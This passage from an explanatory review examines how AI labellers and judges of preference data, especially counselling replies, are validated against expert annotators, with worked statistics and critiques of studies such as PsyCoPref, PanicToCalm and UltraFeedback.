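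The tolerance strongly affects the result. Suppose three experts label 100 pairs, and the developer sets the first expert aside. The other two disagree on 30 pairs, which count as ties because any label matches one of them. On the remaining 70, only the first expert matches them on 12 pairs, and only the AI labeller matches them on 6. Then $\rho^h$ is 0.94 and $\rho^f$ is 0.88. The expert did better, but the labeller wins with a tolerance of 0.2, with a p-value below 0.001, and doesn't win with a tolerance of 0.1.

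Calderon and colleagues introduced the tolerance because AI labels are cheaper and quicker to get. They recommend 0.2 when the annotators are experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers, so the tolerance is largest where human labels are most expensive. These values may suit a research budget, but they don't account for how many wrong labels a training run can tolerate. A developer who cares about that should base the tolerance on it.

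They tried the test on six models and ten datasets. At tolerances above 0.3, almost every model passed on almost every dataset. Below 0.05, all failed on every dataset but one. At the recommended values, results were mixed. The dataset most like preference labelling was MT-Bench, in which experts compared two conversations with different chatbots. No model passed on it, although GPT-4o matched the experts' majority 68% of the time. GPT-4o did pass on a set of expert assessments of emotional support for LGBTQ+ teenagers, but when the researchers tested ten aspects of that support separately, no model passed on four of them. The LEXam paper, which presents a benchmark built from law exams, reports a pass in a comparison with legal experts.

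A labeller can also pass without telling good items from bad. On SummEval, people gave 89% of the summaries the top score for consistency with the source. The small model Mistral-7B gave the top score about as often and passed. Some better models gave it only about 30% of the time and failed. Across all the SummEval scores, Mistral's correlation with human scores was only 0.12. Calderon and colleagues think its pass fairly reflects how closely it matched the human labels, and they offer a weighted version of the test for unbalanced data. A developer who needs to find the few inconsistent summaries should use the weighted version, for the same reasons that a high AC1 is misleading when one label dominates.

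### The z-score test in Judge's Verdict

Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*, took a different approach to 54 AI judges. Three trained annotators and each judge scored 1,994 answers as 0, 0.5 or 1 by comparing them with a reference answer. A judge first had to reach a correlation of 0.80 with the annotators' average score, and 36 did. The researchers then calculated each judge's mean kappa with the three annotators and converted it to a z-score:

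$$z = \frac{\bar\kappa_{\text{judge}} - \mu_{\text{human}}}{\sigma_{\text{human}}}$$

Here $\mu_{\text{human}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{human}}$ are the mean and standard deviation of kappa across the three possible pairs of annotators. Han and colleagues called a judge "human-like" if $z$ was between −1 and 1, and "super-consistent" if $z$ was above 1. Twenty-three judges were human-like and four were super-consistent. The researchers suggest that a super-consistent judge might be more reliable than people or might be oversimplifying. Under the simple error model, a judge that makes fewer independent mistakes than the annotators would have this kind of score.

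The standard deviation in the z-score comes from only three kappas and describes how much the pairs of annotators differed. Although the z-score resembles a significance test, it does not measure uncertainty due to the sample of answers, and collecting ten times as many answers would not shrink the standard deviation. If all three pairs happened to have almost the same kappa, a judge could fail because its kappa was slightly lower. If one annotator often disagreed with the others, a much worse judge could pass.

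The human mean in the test also varied with the judge being compared. Two annotators had an average kappa of 0.801, but the published z-scores cross zero at a judge's kappa of about 0.78. Lowering the cut-off from 1 to 0.5 reduces the number of judges in the top tier from 27 to 18, while raising it to 1.96 increases the number to 33. The high human baseline is more useful here, because a judge with a kappa close to 0.80 must agree with people on most answers, whatever its z-score.

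### Why replacement tests get easier when experts disagree

Both tests compare a labeller with the experts but set no minimum for how well the experts must agree. A coin makes the consequence clear. Suppose that three equally reliable experts choose between two responses, and let $A$ be the share of pairs on which any two of them agree. All three then agree on a share $(3A-1)/2$ of the pairs. Set one expert aside. That expert matches an agreed verdict of the other two on $(3A-1)/2$ of the pairs, and a coin matches one on $A/2$. In the alternative annotator test, the coin's expected shortfall is therefore

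$$\rho^h - \rho^f = \frac{3A-1}{2} - \frac{A}{2} = A - \frac{1}{2}$$

If experts agree on 90% of pairs, the coin falls 0.40 short of that rate, twice the recommended tolerance of 0.2, and fails. If they agree on 70%, the shortfall equals the tolerance. Below 70% (a position-coded kappa of 0.40), the coin would pass given enough pairs, although a larger sample normally makes a test harder to pass by chance. At 60%, about 300 pairs would usually be enough.

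This problem arises in practice because experts often agree on fewer than 70% of open-ended preference pairs. The clinicians in the psychotherapy study, for example, agreed on overall preference little more often than chance would predict. A smaller tolerance would reduce the problem. A developer could also run coin flips and a length-based rule through the same test and ignore the result if either passes.

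Dorm and Vesterbacka (2026), in *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science*, avoided this problem when evaluating their own company's literature search product. A language model, Claude Sonnet 5, and a smaller decision model called Jev each checked whether answers to biomedical questions stated, contradicted or failed to address each claim that a good answer should include. Three experts with PhD-level training then labelled 154 claims from a blinded sample of the answers. Before the experts began, the company set the minimum expert alpha for calling a judge adequate. It used Krippendorff's two thresholds, 0.800 for whether an answer stated a claim and 0.667 for all three labels.

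| | Claude Sonnet 5 | Jev | Two experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winning rate in the alternative annotator test | 100% | 100% | – |
| Agreement with the experts' majority | 90% | 85% | – |
| Mean kappa with an expert | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.48 |

Both judges beat all three experts in the test. But the experts' alpha was only 0.53 on whether a claim was stated and 0.49 with all three labels, both below the required minimums. Dorm and Vesterbacka drew no conclusion about whether either judge was adequate. They note that the test becomes easier as a panel disagrees more, and they describe the results as alignment with a noisy panel.

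Under the simple error model, the kappas of 0.48 and 0.59 would mean that each expert is right on about 85% of claims and Claude on about 93%. The calculation is rough because there were three labels, which were not equally common. It also depends on the experts' mistakes being independent and on each claim having a right answer. The experts' alpha ranged from 0.75 on sepsis to 0.20 on immunology, though the immunology figure comes from only 16 claims. A single baseline for all biomedical questions would hide that variation.

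A developer can apply the same two conditions to preference labels: the experts should agree with one another well enough to serve as a standard, and the AI labeller should agree with them as well as another expert would. The second condition matters only if the first is met.

### Three psychiatrists, 360 responses

The error model assumes that when experts disagree, at least one of them has made a mistake. Suppose instead that therapists belong to two schools of equal size and always follow their school's preferences. The schools prefer the same reply on 60% of pairs and opposite replies on the other 40%. Two therapists chosen at random will agree on 80% of pairs, for a kappa of 0.60. Under the error model, this would imply that each is wrong on about 11% of pairs. An AI labeller that followed one school exactly would agree with therapists as often as they agree with one another. On the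 40% of pairs where the schools differ, the majority label would depend on which school had more members on the panel.

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, looked for this sort of disagreement among psychiatrists. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each replied to 90 invented messages about mental health problems, which varied in severity and in how directly the person described them. Three certified psychiatrists spent 90 minutes practising with the scoring guide and discussing their differences. They then scored all 360 responses from 1 to 5 on eight factors, without knowing which model wrote each one, and gave interviews afterwards.

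The main statistic was the intraclass correlation, the proportion of variation in the scores that comes from real differences between responses:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{responses}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{responses}} + \sigma^2_{\text{raters}} + \sigma^2_{\text{residual}}}$$

The rater term covers differences in strictness between psychiatrists, and the residual covers everything else. By a common rule of thumb, values below 0.40 are poor.

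| Factor | ICC, one psychiatrist | ICC, mean of three | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 | −0.203 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 | −0.014 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 | −0.001 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 | 0.067 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | 0.435 | −0.024 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.507 | 0.062 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.532 | 0.131 |
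| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 | 0.209 |

No factor came close to acceptable reliability. With all factors pooled, the reliability of one psychiatrist's scores was 0.269, so nearly three quarters of the variation in scores did not come from differences between the responses. Averaging scores from more psychiatrists makes the mean more reliable. The Spearman-Brown formula implies that reaching 0.80 would take 11 psychiatrists overall and 42 for the boundaries factor.

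Disagreement also varied by topic. Jafari and colleagues measured how far the psychiatrists' scores lay from their mean. The average distance was 0.602 points for responses about hallucinations, 0.598 for suicide, 0.566 for self-harm and 0.461 for ADHD. They emphasise suicide and self-harm, which were near the top but not clearly the most disputed. The gap between suicide and ADHD was only 0.14 points (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.26), but it still suggests that experts do not agree most closely where mistakes are most dangerous.

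The interviews suggest some reasons. Expert A's first concern was whether a response could hurt someone, and A gave the highest scores on average. Expert B cared about whether the user would go on to seek help, and thought that a safe but cold response might make them close the chat for good. Expert C, whose scores were the lowest, emphasised the user's culture and circumstances, which the model could not know.

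On boundaries, C gave high marks only if the response explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI, not a professional. Few did, and C gave 332 of the 360 responses a score of 2. A required only that a response suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy, and A's scores ranged from 3 to 5. This difference explains most of the negative alpha. Alpha pools all the scores to estimate chance disagreement, so when two people use separate parts of the scale, their scores for the same response differ more than scores drawn at random from the pool. C barely distinguished between the responses, so the negative alpha doesn't mean that C disliked the ones A liked.

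A constant difference in strictness doesn't affect preference labels. If A scores a pair of replies 5 and 4 while C scores it 3 and 2, they prefer the same reply. The low figures for absolute scores therefore don't show that psychiatrists would disagree as much about which of two replies is better. Their different priorities would still matter, though, because B might prefer the warmer reply and C the one with a disclaimer.

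Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement comes from coherent clinical philosophies rather than measurement error. The boundaries scores support this conclusion fairly well, because C could state the rule and applied it consistently. The evidence for the other factors is weaker. Each psychiatrist scored each response only once, so we can't tell how often they would have disagreed with themselves. People asked to explain their scores afterwards may also describe more consistent principles than they used.

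The harm scores are also difficult to interpret. The paper states that 5 is the best score on every factor, but treats C's high harm averages, 4.73 and 4.78, as a sign that C saw more danger. If 5 was the best score, C saw the least harm in the responses. The researchers call the study an existence proof from three psychiatrists trained in the United States, and want other panels to repeat it.

### 5,651 comparisons of research reports

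Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected a much larger set of expert judgements on actual preference pairs for *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*. They recruited 16 people with at least a master's degree to compare long reports written by AI systems, and three of them judged each of 5,651 pairs. Two judges of the same pair agreed 71.4% of the time, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.428, exactly what the rule for balanced labels predicts. All three agreed on 57.8% of pairs.

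Kappa was 0.503 for reports on law and regulation and 0.476 for science and technology, but 0.371 for daily life and 0.348 for the arts. Lv and colleagues attribute the difference to how well readers can verify a report's claims. They had removed weak reports and kept the two best for each question, so agreement on a random pair of reports would probably be higher.

They call 71.4% a practical upper bound for any model trained on these labels. Their best model matched the experts' majority on 65.7% of the held-out pairs, which they interpret as closing most of the gap. Whether that is right depends on where the disagreement comes from, and two extreme cases fit the published agreement equally well.

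| | Each expert makes mistakes on 17% of pairs | 43% of pairs are clear and the rest are toss-ups |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between two experts | 71.4% | 71.4% |
| Match between a fourth expert and the majority of three | 77.5% | 71.4% |
| Match between the best possible labeller and that majority | 92% | 71.4% |

In the first case, all pairs are equally difficult and experts make errors independently. The model would be about 12 points below a fourth expert and 26 below a perfect labeller. In the second case, nobody could predict a new panel's majority more than 71.4% of the time, and the model is already close to that limit. A developer can't distinguish between these cases with three labels per pair, because in both the experts split two to one on about 43% of pairs. The developer would need a larger panel to label some of the pairs. If most of the pairs that split the first three experts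 also split ten experts evenly, they are probably toss-ups.

### When more than one answer is acceptable

Experts may also disagree because their instructions force them to choose. A therapist might find both replies to the frightened client acceptable but have to pick one. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) showed in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* that forced choices can lead a developer to select the wrong AI judge.

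In a hypothetical set of 100 pairs, one reply is clearly better in 60. In the other 40, experts find either reply reasonable but choose the warmer one when they have to pick. One judge is right on all 60 clear pairs and picks the more thorough reply in the other 40. A second judge gets 10 of the clear pairs wrong and picks the warmer reply in the other 40.

| | First judge | Second judge |
|---|---|---|
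| Matches the experts' forced choice | 60 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Gives an answer the experts find acceptable | 100 of 100 | 90 of 100 |

A developer who compared forced choices would select the second judge, although it is the only one that makes mistakes. Collecting more forced choices wouldn't help, since the experts would keep choosing the warmer reply. Guerdan and colleagues prove more generally that, even if raters never make careless errors, forced choices can't show which sets of answers people would accept unless there is an option for every such set.

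This argument is strongest for labels such as "toxic" or "safe". With preferences, the developer may want to know about a consistent lean towards warmth, even if the experts would tolerate either reply. The first judge's 40 mismatches should still be treated as less serious than failures to spot a dangerous reply.

In a case study, the researchers compared five language models as judges of whether online comments were toxic. The human raters had not said which other answers they would have accepted, so the researchers tried different assumptions about how many of those who answered "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic". They then measured how often each model's decision on whether to allow a comment matched the human raters' decision.

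If 20% or fewer would have accepted "toxic", the usual comparison with majority labels selected the best judge, Claude Sonnet 3.5. At 30%, it still selected Claude, although Claude matched the raters' decisions on 55% of comments and Mistral Small matched them on 84%. Claude's result was therefore 34% worse in relative terms. Guerdan and colleagues highlight this figure, but it depends on an unchecked assumption about the raters.

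Their main remedy is to ask each rater for every answer that rater considers reasonable. A developer can then compare the judge's values of $\Omega_k$, the probability that a rater's set includes answer $k$, with the human values, for example by their mean squared difference. For preference pairs, a simpler option is to let experts answer "first", "second" or "either is acceptable". In simulations, one rating per item with a complete set of options worked as well as three ratings per item with an incomplete set. If a dataset contains only forced choices, they recommend comparing the full distribution of human answers with the judge's distribution instead of using a majority label.

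The new measures can also select a poor judge. When the assumed share in the case study was 10%, the mean squared difference selected Mistral Small, which matched the raters' decisions on 26% of comments, compared with 66% for Claude. A judge's probabilities can be close to the human ones on average and still fall on the wrong side of the cut-off for many comments. The developer should therefore also test how often the judge leads to the right decision about, for example, which pairs to keep for training.

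### Train the experts or keep their disagreement

One response to low agreement is to write better instructions and train people to follow them. Han and colleagues did this, and their annotators studied model examples and had to reach 80% accuracy on a 350-task pilot before starting the main work. Their alpha was 0.79, but they also had a reference answer for every item, which psychiatrists judging a reply to a suicidal person do not have. Redpine's experts could also check against written claims, yet their agreement reached only 0.53. Training may account for some of that difference, though the tasks also differed, and the alpha of 0.79 gave partial credit for near misses.

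Jafari and colleagues doubt that more training would have helped their psychiatrists. They argue that prolonged discussion could produce conformity instead of independent judgement, and that settling the disputes would have required someone to give up a defensible clinical view. Expert B said that no objective test can show whether a response is good.

The boundaries factor suggests that both sides are partly right. A guide could state that a response gets a high score only if it reminds the user that it comes from an AI. All three psychiatrists could apply that rule, and agreement would almost certainly rise. But whoever wrote the guide would have settled the dispute in C's favour, and A would be following a rule A considers unnecessary. High agreement after training is good evidence that experts can apply a standard consistently, but not that they would have chosen it.

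The alternative is to keep the disagreement as data. Jafari and colleagues recommend asking experts to describe their clinical approach before they start scoring, keeping each person's scores separate, and measuring agreement on every factor before deciding whether to average. They want a human to review the case, or the AI system to respond more cautiously, where experts differ most. A developer can also report an AI labeller's agreement with each expert, which would show whether its labels match only one school's scores.

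This approach costs more because it takes more than a few experts to represent every school of thought. It also postpones the decision about how much weight each view gets. The developer has to make that decision eventually, because a reward model usually gives each reply a single score. If two of three experts prefer a reply, training on a soft label of 0.67 gives every expert equal weight, whether the third disagreed on principle or out of carelessness.

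Experts can label some of the same pairs again a few weeks later, without seeing their earlier answers, to help separate noise from real disagreement. If they repeat their own choice 95% of the time but agree with one another only 70% of the time, carelessness can't explain most of the disagreement. If they repeat their own choice only 72% of the time, the disagreement is mostly noise, and clearer instructions or more labels per pair should help. The developer could also show experts one another's reasons and count how many change their labels. Experts who had overlooked something will often do so, while those who disagree about priorities mostly won't.

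## How model-generated preference datasets have been validated

Two psychotherapists labelled the same 200 pairs from the counselling dataset PsyCoPref, providing an expert baseline. Zhang and colleagues report that the therapists agreed on 174 pairs (87%). One therapist matched the dataset's labels on 184 pairs and the other on 170, an average of 88.5%. The paper reports only raw agreement. Calculated from those figures, assuming the labels are coded by position and balanced, kappa would be 0.74 between the therapists, and 0.84 and 0.70 between each therapist and the dataset.

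GPT-4o, which produced the labels, agreed with the two therapists about as well as they agreed with each other. It agreed with the first therapist on ten more pairs than the therapists agreed on, and with the second on four fewer.

If the therapists had to pick one reply for each pair, the dataset's label matched exactly one of them on each of the 26 pairs where they disagreed. It matched the first therapist on 20 of these pairs and the second on 6. These pairs account for 26 of the 354 matches. The other 328 must come from 164 pairs on which both therapists agreed with the label, which leaves 10 pairs on which both rejected it.

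The 10 pairs that both therapists rejected are the most likely to be labelling errors, while the 26 split pairs may be differences of opinion. A developer would learn more from reading those 10 pairs than from the 88.5% average, which does not distinguish between the two kinds of mismatch.

### Removing the close pairs

GPT-4o scored all four replies to a client message together, one principle at a time. To form a pair, two replies needed average scores at least one point apart, which meant a difference of at least seven points in their totals across the seven principles.

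Four replies can form six pairs, so the 23,192 training messages could have produced about 139,000 pairs. This filter kept 34,329 of them, or 25%. For each of the 3,291 test messages, the researchers considered only the pair formed by the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring replies. Of these pairs, 2,324 passed, and the other 29% failed because their scores were less than a point apart.

The researchers explain that replies with similar scores may be hard to tell apart. That is a sensible reason to leave them out of training, but it also suggests that therapists would have agreed with GPT-4o less often on the discarded pairs. If they had matched it on 65% of those pairs (an invented figure), agreement across all possible training pairs would have been about 71%.

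Having the therapists label a small sample of the discarded pairs would have tested the filter directly. If they had agreed with GPT-4o on 85% of them, the one-point rule would have discarded a lot of usable data, whereas 55% agreement would have justified the rule well and given a reason not to lower the threshold to half a point.

The results for other models also suggest that many of the remaining pairs were easy. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a general-purpose model, matched 88.2% of the test labels without training on the dataset. Reward models trained on HelpSteer2, a general preference dataset, matched about 82%. But two Skywork reward models that ranked highly on a general benchmark matched only 57.9% and 69.2%, so the pairs were not easy for every model.

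### What the therapists did not check

Zhang and colleagues do not say how they ordered the replies in the 200-pair check, or whether the therapists knew which reply GPT-4o preferred. They say they shuffled the order in a later comparison of finished models. If the preferred reply always came first in the earlier check, an order effect could have raised agreement, and the kappas above would not apply.

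The therapists also judged each pair on every principle, but the paper reports only their overall agreement with the dataset. It therefore doesn't show whether GPT-4o recognised empathy better than it recognised harmful language, for example. This matters because the overall score is a plain average, so a reply can lose two points for harmful content and gain them back for warmth and clarity.

The therapists' pay gives some idea of how closely they read. Each received $1,500 for the whole project, at about $60 an hour, or about 25 hours of work. If each judged both sets of 200 pairs, they had less than four minutes per pair, even before counting the time spent scoring individual replies. That is enough time to form a preference between two short messages, but it leaves little time to check doubtful advice.

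The check also did not cover the labels that trained the best model, PsyCo-Llama3-8B, which used an iterative version of DPO. In each round, the model wrote eight replies to each of 6,400 client messages. A reward model trained on PsyCoPref ranked the replies, and the highest and lowest became a new training pair. These labels came from the reward model, not GPT-4o, and the pairs had no minimum gap, so the therapists' 88.5% agreement is only indirect evidence about them.

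### Reward models that match GPT-4o 98% of the time

The two reward models trained on PsyCoPref matched 98.1% and 97.8% of the test labels. GPT-4o made both the training and test labels, so these figures measure how well the reward models learned to predict GPT-4o. Zhang and colleagues nonetheless take them as evidence that the dataset provides robust supervision for ranking counselling replies.

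In the 200-pair sample, therapists matched GPT-4o's labels 88.5% of the time. If they matched the test labels at the same rate, a reward model that reproduces 98.1% of those labels would match a therapist on between 86.6% and 90.4% of pairs. On most pairs where a therapist disagreed with GPT-4o, the reward model would make the same choice as GPT-4o.

An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on only 10,000 PsyCoPref pairs matched 96.3% of the test labels, while one trained on 10,000 HelpSteer2 pairs matched 85.5%. The 11-point difference could reflect real knowledge of counselling, or features favored in GPT-4o's labels that therapists don't care about.

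Therapists could settle this by labelling only the test pairs on which the two reward models disagree. If they mostly agreed with the model trained on PsyCoPref, the extra points would reflect something therapists value. If they split evenly, the extra points would mostly reflect GPT-4o's preferences. The test set must contain at least 250 such pairs, and labelling them would take about as long as the original check.

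A reward model could also gain accuracy by recognising which model wrote a reply. Zhang and colleagues found that some models' replies were much more likely to be chosen than others', and that replies by models from institutions in non-English-speaking countries were rejected more often. Differences in English fluency could explain this pattern, and therapists might well have the same preferences. Comparing how often GPT-4o and the therapists preferred each model's replies would show whether they did.

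### One model as labeller and judge

GPT-4o was one of the 20 models that wrote replies in the counselling study. It also scored all the replies and later judged the finished models by comparing their replies with its own. Any bias it has could therefore affect both the training labels and the final evaluation. If GPT-4o overvalues long expressions of empathy, for example, a model trained on its labels will learn to write them and then be rated more highly for doing so.

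With GPT-4o as the judge, PsyCo-Llama3-8B's replies beat GPT-4o's own in 87% of comparisons when length was unlimited, and in 77% when the replies had to be about as long as GPT-4o's. Length had a larger effect for the same base model trained directly on PsyCoPref, without the iterative rounds. That model's win rate fell from 72.9% to 49.3%, so much of its apparent advantage over GPT-4o depended on longer replies.

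Zhang and colleagues checked this second use of GPT-4o. The therapists compared replies from PsyCo-Llama3-8B and GPT-4o on 200 new pairs, half with the length limit and half without, and agreed with GPT-4o's judgement in 82.5% of cases. The lower figure is unsurprising because these pairs had not passed through the one-point filter. GPT-4o was also comparing two replies directly this time instead of scoring four.

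With position coding, 82.5% agreement gives a kappa of 0.65. Coding by source could give a much lower kappa. GPT-4o's average win rate for the new model was 82% across the two settings, and the therapists also clearly preferred that model overall. If they preferred it 82% of the time too, a figure assumed here for illustration, a rule that always chose the new model would match them almost as often as GPT-4o did, and GPT-4o's source-coded kappa would be about 0.41. The check supports GPT-4o's conclusion about which model was better more strongly than it supports its judgments of individual replies.

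The therapists' own preferences are more useful here because they don't depend on GPT-4o. They preferred the new model in both settings and on nearly all the principles, but found its replies less clear than GPT-4o's when there was no length limit. The fact that GPT-4o was judging a model trained on GPT-4o's labels therefore doesn't fully explain the new model's overall lead, though it may explain why the win rate was as high as 87%.

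### The same percentage with less agreement

*PanicToCalm* (Lee, Min and colleagues, 2025) reports almost the same main figure for a dataset about panic attacks. GPT-4o played a client having a panic attack and talked to a counselling model. At each turn, the counselling model wrote up to ten candidate replies, and the simulated client scored them from 1 to 5 for empathy and directiveness. The replies with the highest and lowest averages became a preference pair.

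Three experts then labelled 50 pairs in random order. Their majority verdict matched GPT-4o's label on 44 of them (88%), but their agreement with one another was only 0.415 on Gwet's AC2 (95% confidence interval 0.208 to 0.622). AC2 is a version of AC1 that can give partial credit for near misses, but this calculation gave none, so the two statistics are the same here.

If the experts chose first and second replies about equally often, an AC2 of 0.415 means that two of them agreed on about 71% of pairs. AC2 rose to 0.438 when Lee and colleagues added GPT-4o as a fourth labeller, which implies by arithmetic that GPT-4o matched an individual expert roughly 73% of the time. In the PsyCoPref check, two therapists agreed 87% of the time, and GPT-4o agreed with a therapist 88.5% of the time. The two studies look equally good only because Lee and colleagues compared the labels with the experts'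 majority choice, while the PsyCoPref check compared them with individual therapists' choices.

Lee and colleagues describe 0.415 as moderate reliability and regard the rise of 0.023 as further support for GPT-4o. That rise is much smaller than the width of the interval, so it is only weak evidence that GPT-4o agreed with the experts better than they agreed with one another. Fifty pairs are too few to tell whether expert agreement was poor or fairly good.

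How the pairs were made could explain some of the disagreement. All the candidates at each turn came from the same model, whereas PsyCoPref compared replies from different models. Taking the best and worst of ten replies should increase the contrast, but Lee and colleagues describe no minimum gap, so if all ten were sound, the experts had to choose between two good replies.

The full training set of 19,103 pairs also includes pairs about when to move to the next stage of the conversation. In those, the preferred option was the one that matched the simulated client's decision. The experts were asked which response was more appropriate, and the published result doesn't separate the two kinds of pair, so it is unclear how well the 88% applies to timing decisions.

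GPT-4o was imitating a client, but experts checked its choices, which leaves open whose preferences should count. Lee and colleagues later asked three people with professional counselling backgrounds and three with experience of panic or anxiety disorders to compare the finished model with GPT-4o. The professionals preferred the finished model 66.0% of the time and GPT-4o 30.3%. The people with lived experience were almost evenly split, at 41.7% and 42.3%, and gave more weight to empathy. A check by people who had experienced panic attacks might therefore have given a different agreement rate.

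The same paper reports a much higher AC2, 0.861, for a different task. Three people scored 130 generated conversations from 1 to 5 to test the GPT-4o scores that the researchers had used to remove poor conversations. The AC2 was calculated with quadratic weights, which count a 4 against a 5 as 94% agreement. In a separate review of 100 conversations, experts gave almost every one a score of 3 or more, so large mismatches were probably rare among the 130 too. The 0.861 shows that the raters' scores were usually close, but it is weak evidence of whether they would prefer the same one of two similar replies.

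Lee and colleagues knew their model might have learned to suit GPT-4o's preferences in particular, so they repeated the evaluation with Gemini 2.0 as both the simulated client and the judge. Gemini still preferred the finished model to GPT-4o and to an earlier version of the model. This makes a bias unique to GPT-4o a less likely explanation, but it doesn't rule out a bias that GPT-4o and Gemini share.

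### Labels that annotators only had to confirm

The highest agreement figure comes from a dataset of dilemmas in which two values conflict. In *Meet Dynamic Individual Preferences*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write everyday decisions with two to five options and label each option with the value it reflected. One option might be labeled risk-taking and another risk-averse.

Annotators saw the options from 200 of these scenarios together with their labels and judged whether the labels were correct. They confirmed 98.29% of the labels and agreed with one another 97.23% of the time. Wang and colleagues conclude from this that their method is reliable.

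Seeing the labels could have anchored the annotators' judgements. In a blind check, they would have seen each option without its label and said which value it reflected. Agreement with the labels might still have been high, because GPT-4o had written each option to express a particular value, and recognising that value is much easier than deciding which of two counselling replies is better.

The 97.23% agreement between annotators is also close to what chance would produce. Two people who each confirm 98.29% of labels at random will agree 96.6% of the time. If that confirmation rate held for the items that several annotators saw, these figures would give a kappa of only about 0.18. As with the physicians who approved nearly every tag, high acceptance suggests that most labels are reasonable but gives little evidence that annotators can agree on which ones are bad.

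Wang and colleagues used a similar check for the scores GPT gave to open-ended answers. Annotators saw each answer with its score and accepted 83% of the scores as reasonable. Some noted that GPT gave slightly higher scores to fluent answers that did not fully reflect the intended value. Acceptance was 15 points lower for scoring open-ended answers than for naming the value behind a prepared option, even though annotators saw the model's output in both checks.

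### General-purpose datasets

Large general-purpose datasets cover so many subjects that it is hard to say who counts as an expert. *UltraFeedback* (2023) is an influential early example. It contains 63,967 instructions and 255,864 responses from a pool of 17 models, according to *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (2025). GPT-4 scored each response for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness.

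UltraFeedback checked GPT-4's judgements on 100 pairs of responses from each of four test sets, only one of which was its own. Three independent annotators compared the responses and could declare a tie. GPT-4 agreed with an individual annotator 59.7% of the time on average, and the annotators agreed with one another at similar rates.

The paper gives 33% as the rate of random agreement, which would make the chance-corrected value 0.40. That rate holds only if labellers choose wins, losses and ties equally often. If ties made up 10% of each labeller's labels and the rest were split evenly between wins and losses, the agreement expected by chance would be 41.5% and the corrected value would fall to 0.31.

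GPT-4 matched the annotators' majority vote 68.6% of the time, more often than it matched individual annotators. *UltraFeedback* interprets the increase as a sign that GPT-4 reflects collective human preferences better than individual ones. But any reasonably accurate labeller would score higher against a majority vote.

These rates are far below PsyCoPref's 88.5%, but the comparison is unfair to UltraFeedback because ties lower raw agreement and its check did not depend on a one-point gap. According to *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM Alignment?* (2025), researchers usually turn UltraFeedback's scores into pairs by taking the highest-scoring response as the chosen one and picking the rejected one at random from the other three. The rejected response can therefore be nearly as good as the chosen one.

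UltraFeedback was useful despite its modest agreement with annotators. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) compared preference datasets and found that UltraFeedback gave the best overall results. Other researchers have since reused its prompts and responses with new labels. For example, *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* relabelled the pairs with PairRM, a model that compares responses, so that all its training data would have the same labeller. The human check of GPT-4's labels provides no evidence about PairRM's labels, even though the responses are the same.

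*ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), which studies how to choose the most informative pairs, also uses a large language model in place of human annotators. Its researchers say they validated this setup with extensive experiments on different judges, prompts and scoring methods. Such experiments can identify the best setup among those tested, but they measure agreement with experts only if experts supplied the reference labels.

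### Experts against model judges

*Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024) gives some idea of how well model judges matched experts on specialised questions before most of these datasets appeared. The researchers recruited ten registered dietitians, with an average of 9.6 years of experience, and ten clinical psychologists, with an average of 15.2. The researchers wrote 25 instructions for each field, covering subjects such as food allergies, depression and suicide, and had the experts and the model judges compare two responses to each.

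Szymanski and colleagues found that experts agreed with LLM judges on 68% of overall preferences in dietetics and 64% in mental health. If preferences are coded by position and the labels are balanced, chance agreement is 50%, and these rates give kappas of 0.36 and 0.28. They concluded that experts should remain part of the evaluation process.

The rise from 64% in 2024 to 88.5% for PsyCoPref may partly reflect better model judges, but these studies differed in too many other ways to show how much judges have improved. The PsyCoPref therapists worked from the same principles as GPT-4o, on pairs that GPT-4o had already separated easily. In the psychotherapy study by Beikzadeh and colleagues, a newer judge, GPT-5, compared replies that had passed no such filter, and it matched the clinicians' majority on only 70.3% of untied questions.

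In *Roleplaying with Structure*, Vu, Tan and colleagues (2025) compared expert and model ratings of whole therapy conversations. They sampled five conversations generated by each of seven language models. Two therapists and four model judges, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored the same 35 conversations on nine therapist skills, such as emotional validation and guided discovery. Each skill earned up to two points, for a maximum of 18.

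The model judges gave scores close to the maximum, while the therapists were more critical. GPT-4o's and Gemini's scores correlated moderately with the therapists'. The model judges' scores correlated more strongly with one another, especially among the larger models. Two models can agree because they share preferences that experts lack, which is a good reason for caution about PanicToCalm's check with Gemini.

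The judges and therapists also ranked the sources differently. The judges placed Qwen2.5's conversations in the bottom two for therapist skill, but the therapists gave them 15.2 points, just below the top score of 15.3. The judges ranked Nemotron's conversations second, while the therapists ranked them second from last, at 13.2. With only five conversations per source, some of these differences could be due to chance.

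The therapists were not a very reliable standard either. Their intraclass correlation was 0.45, which Vu and colleagues call moderate, noting that the therapists came from different schools of therapy. Still, the judges were more generous than the therapists. Pairwise preferences would not reveal this if the judges were equally generous to every conversation.

The table sets out what each study checked and how it selected the items. The results are as published, without the conversions to kappa.

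| Source | What the labels record | Sample checked | People who checked | Published result | How items were selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues (PsyCoPref) | Better counselling reply | 200 of 36,653 pairs | Two psychotherapists | 88.5% average raw agreement; 87% between therapists | Only pairs at least one point apart |
| Lee and colleagues (PanicToCalm) | Better reply during a panic attack | 50 pairs; training set of 19,103 | Three experts | 88% match with the majority; AC2 of 0.415 among experts | Highest against lowest of up to ten candidates |
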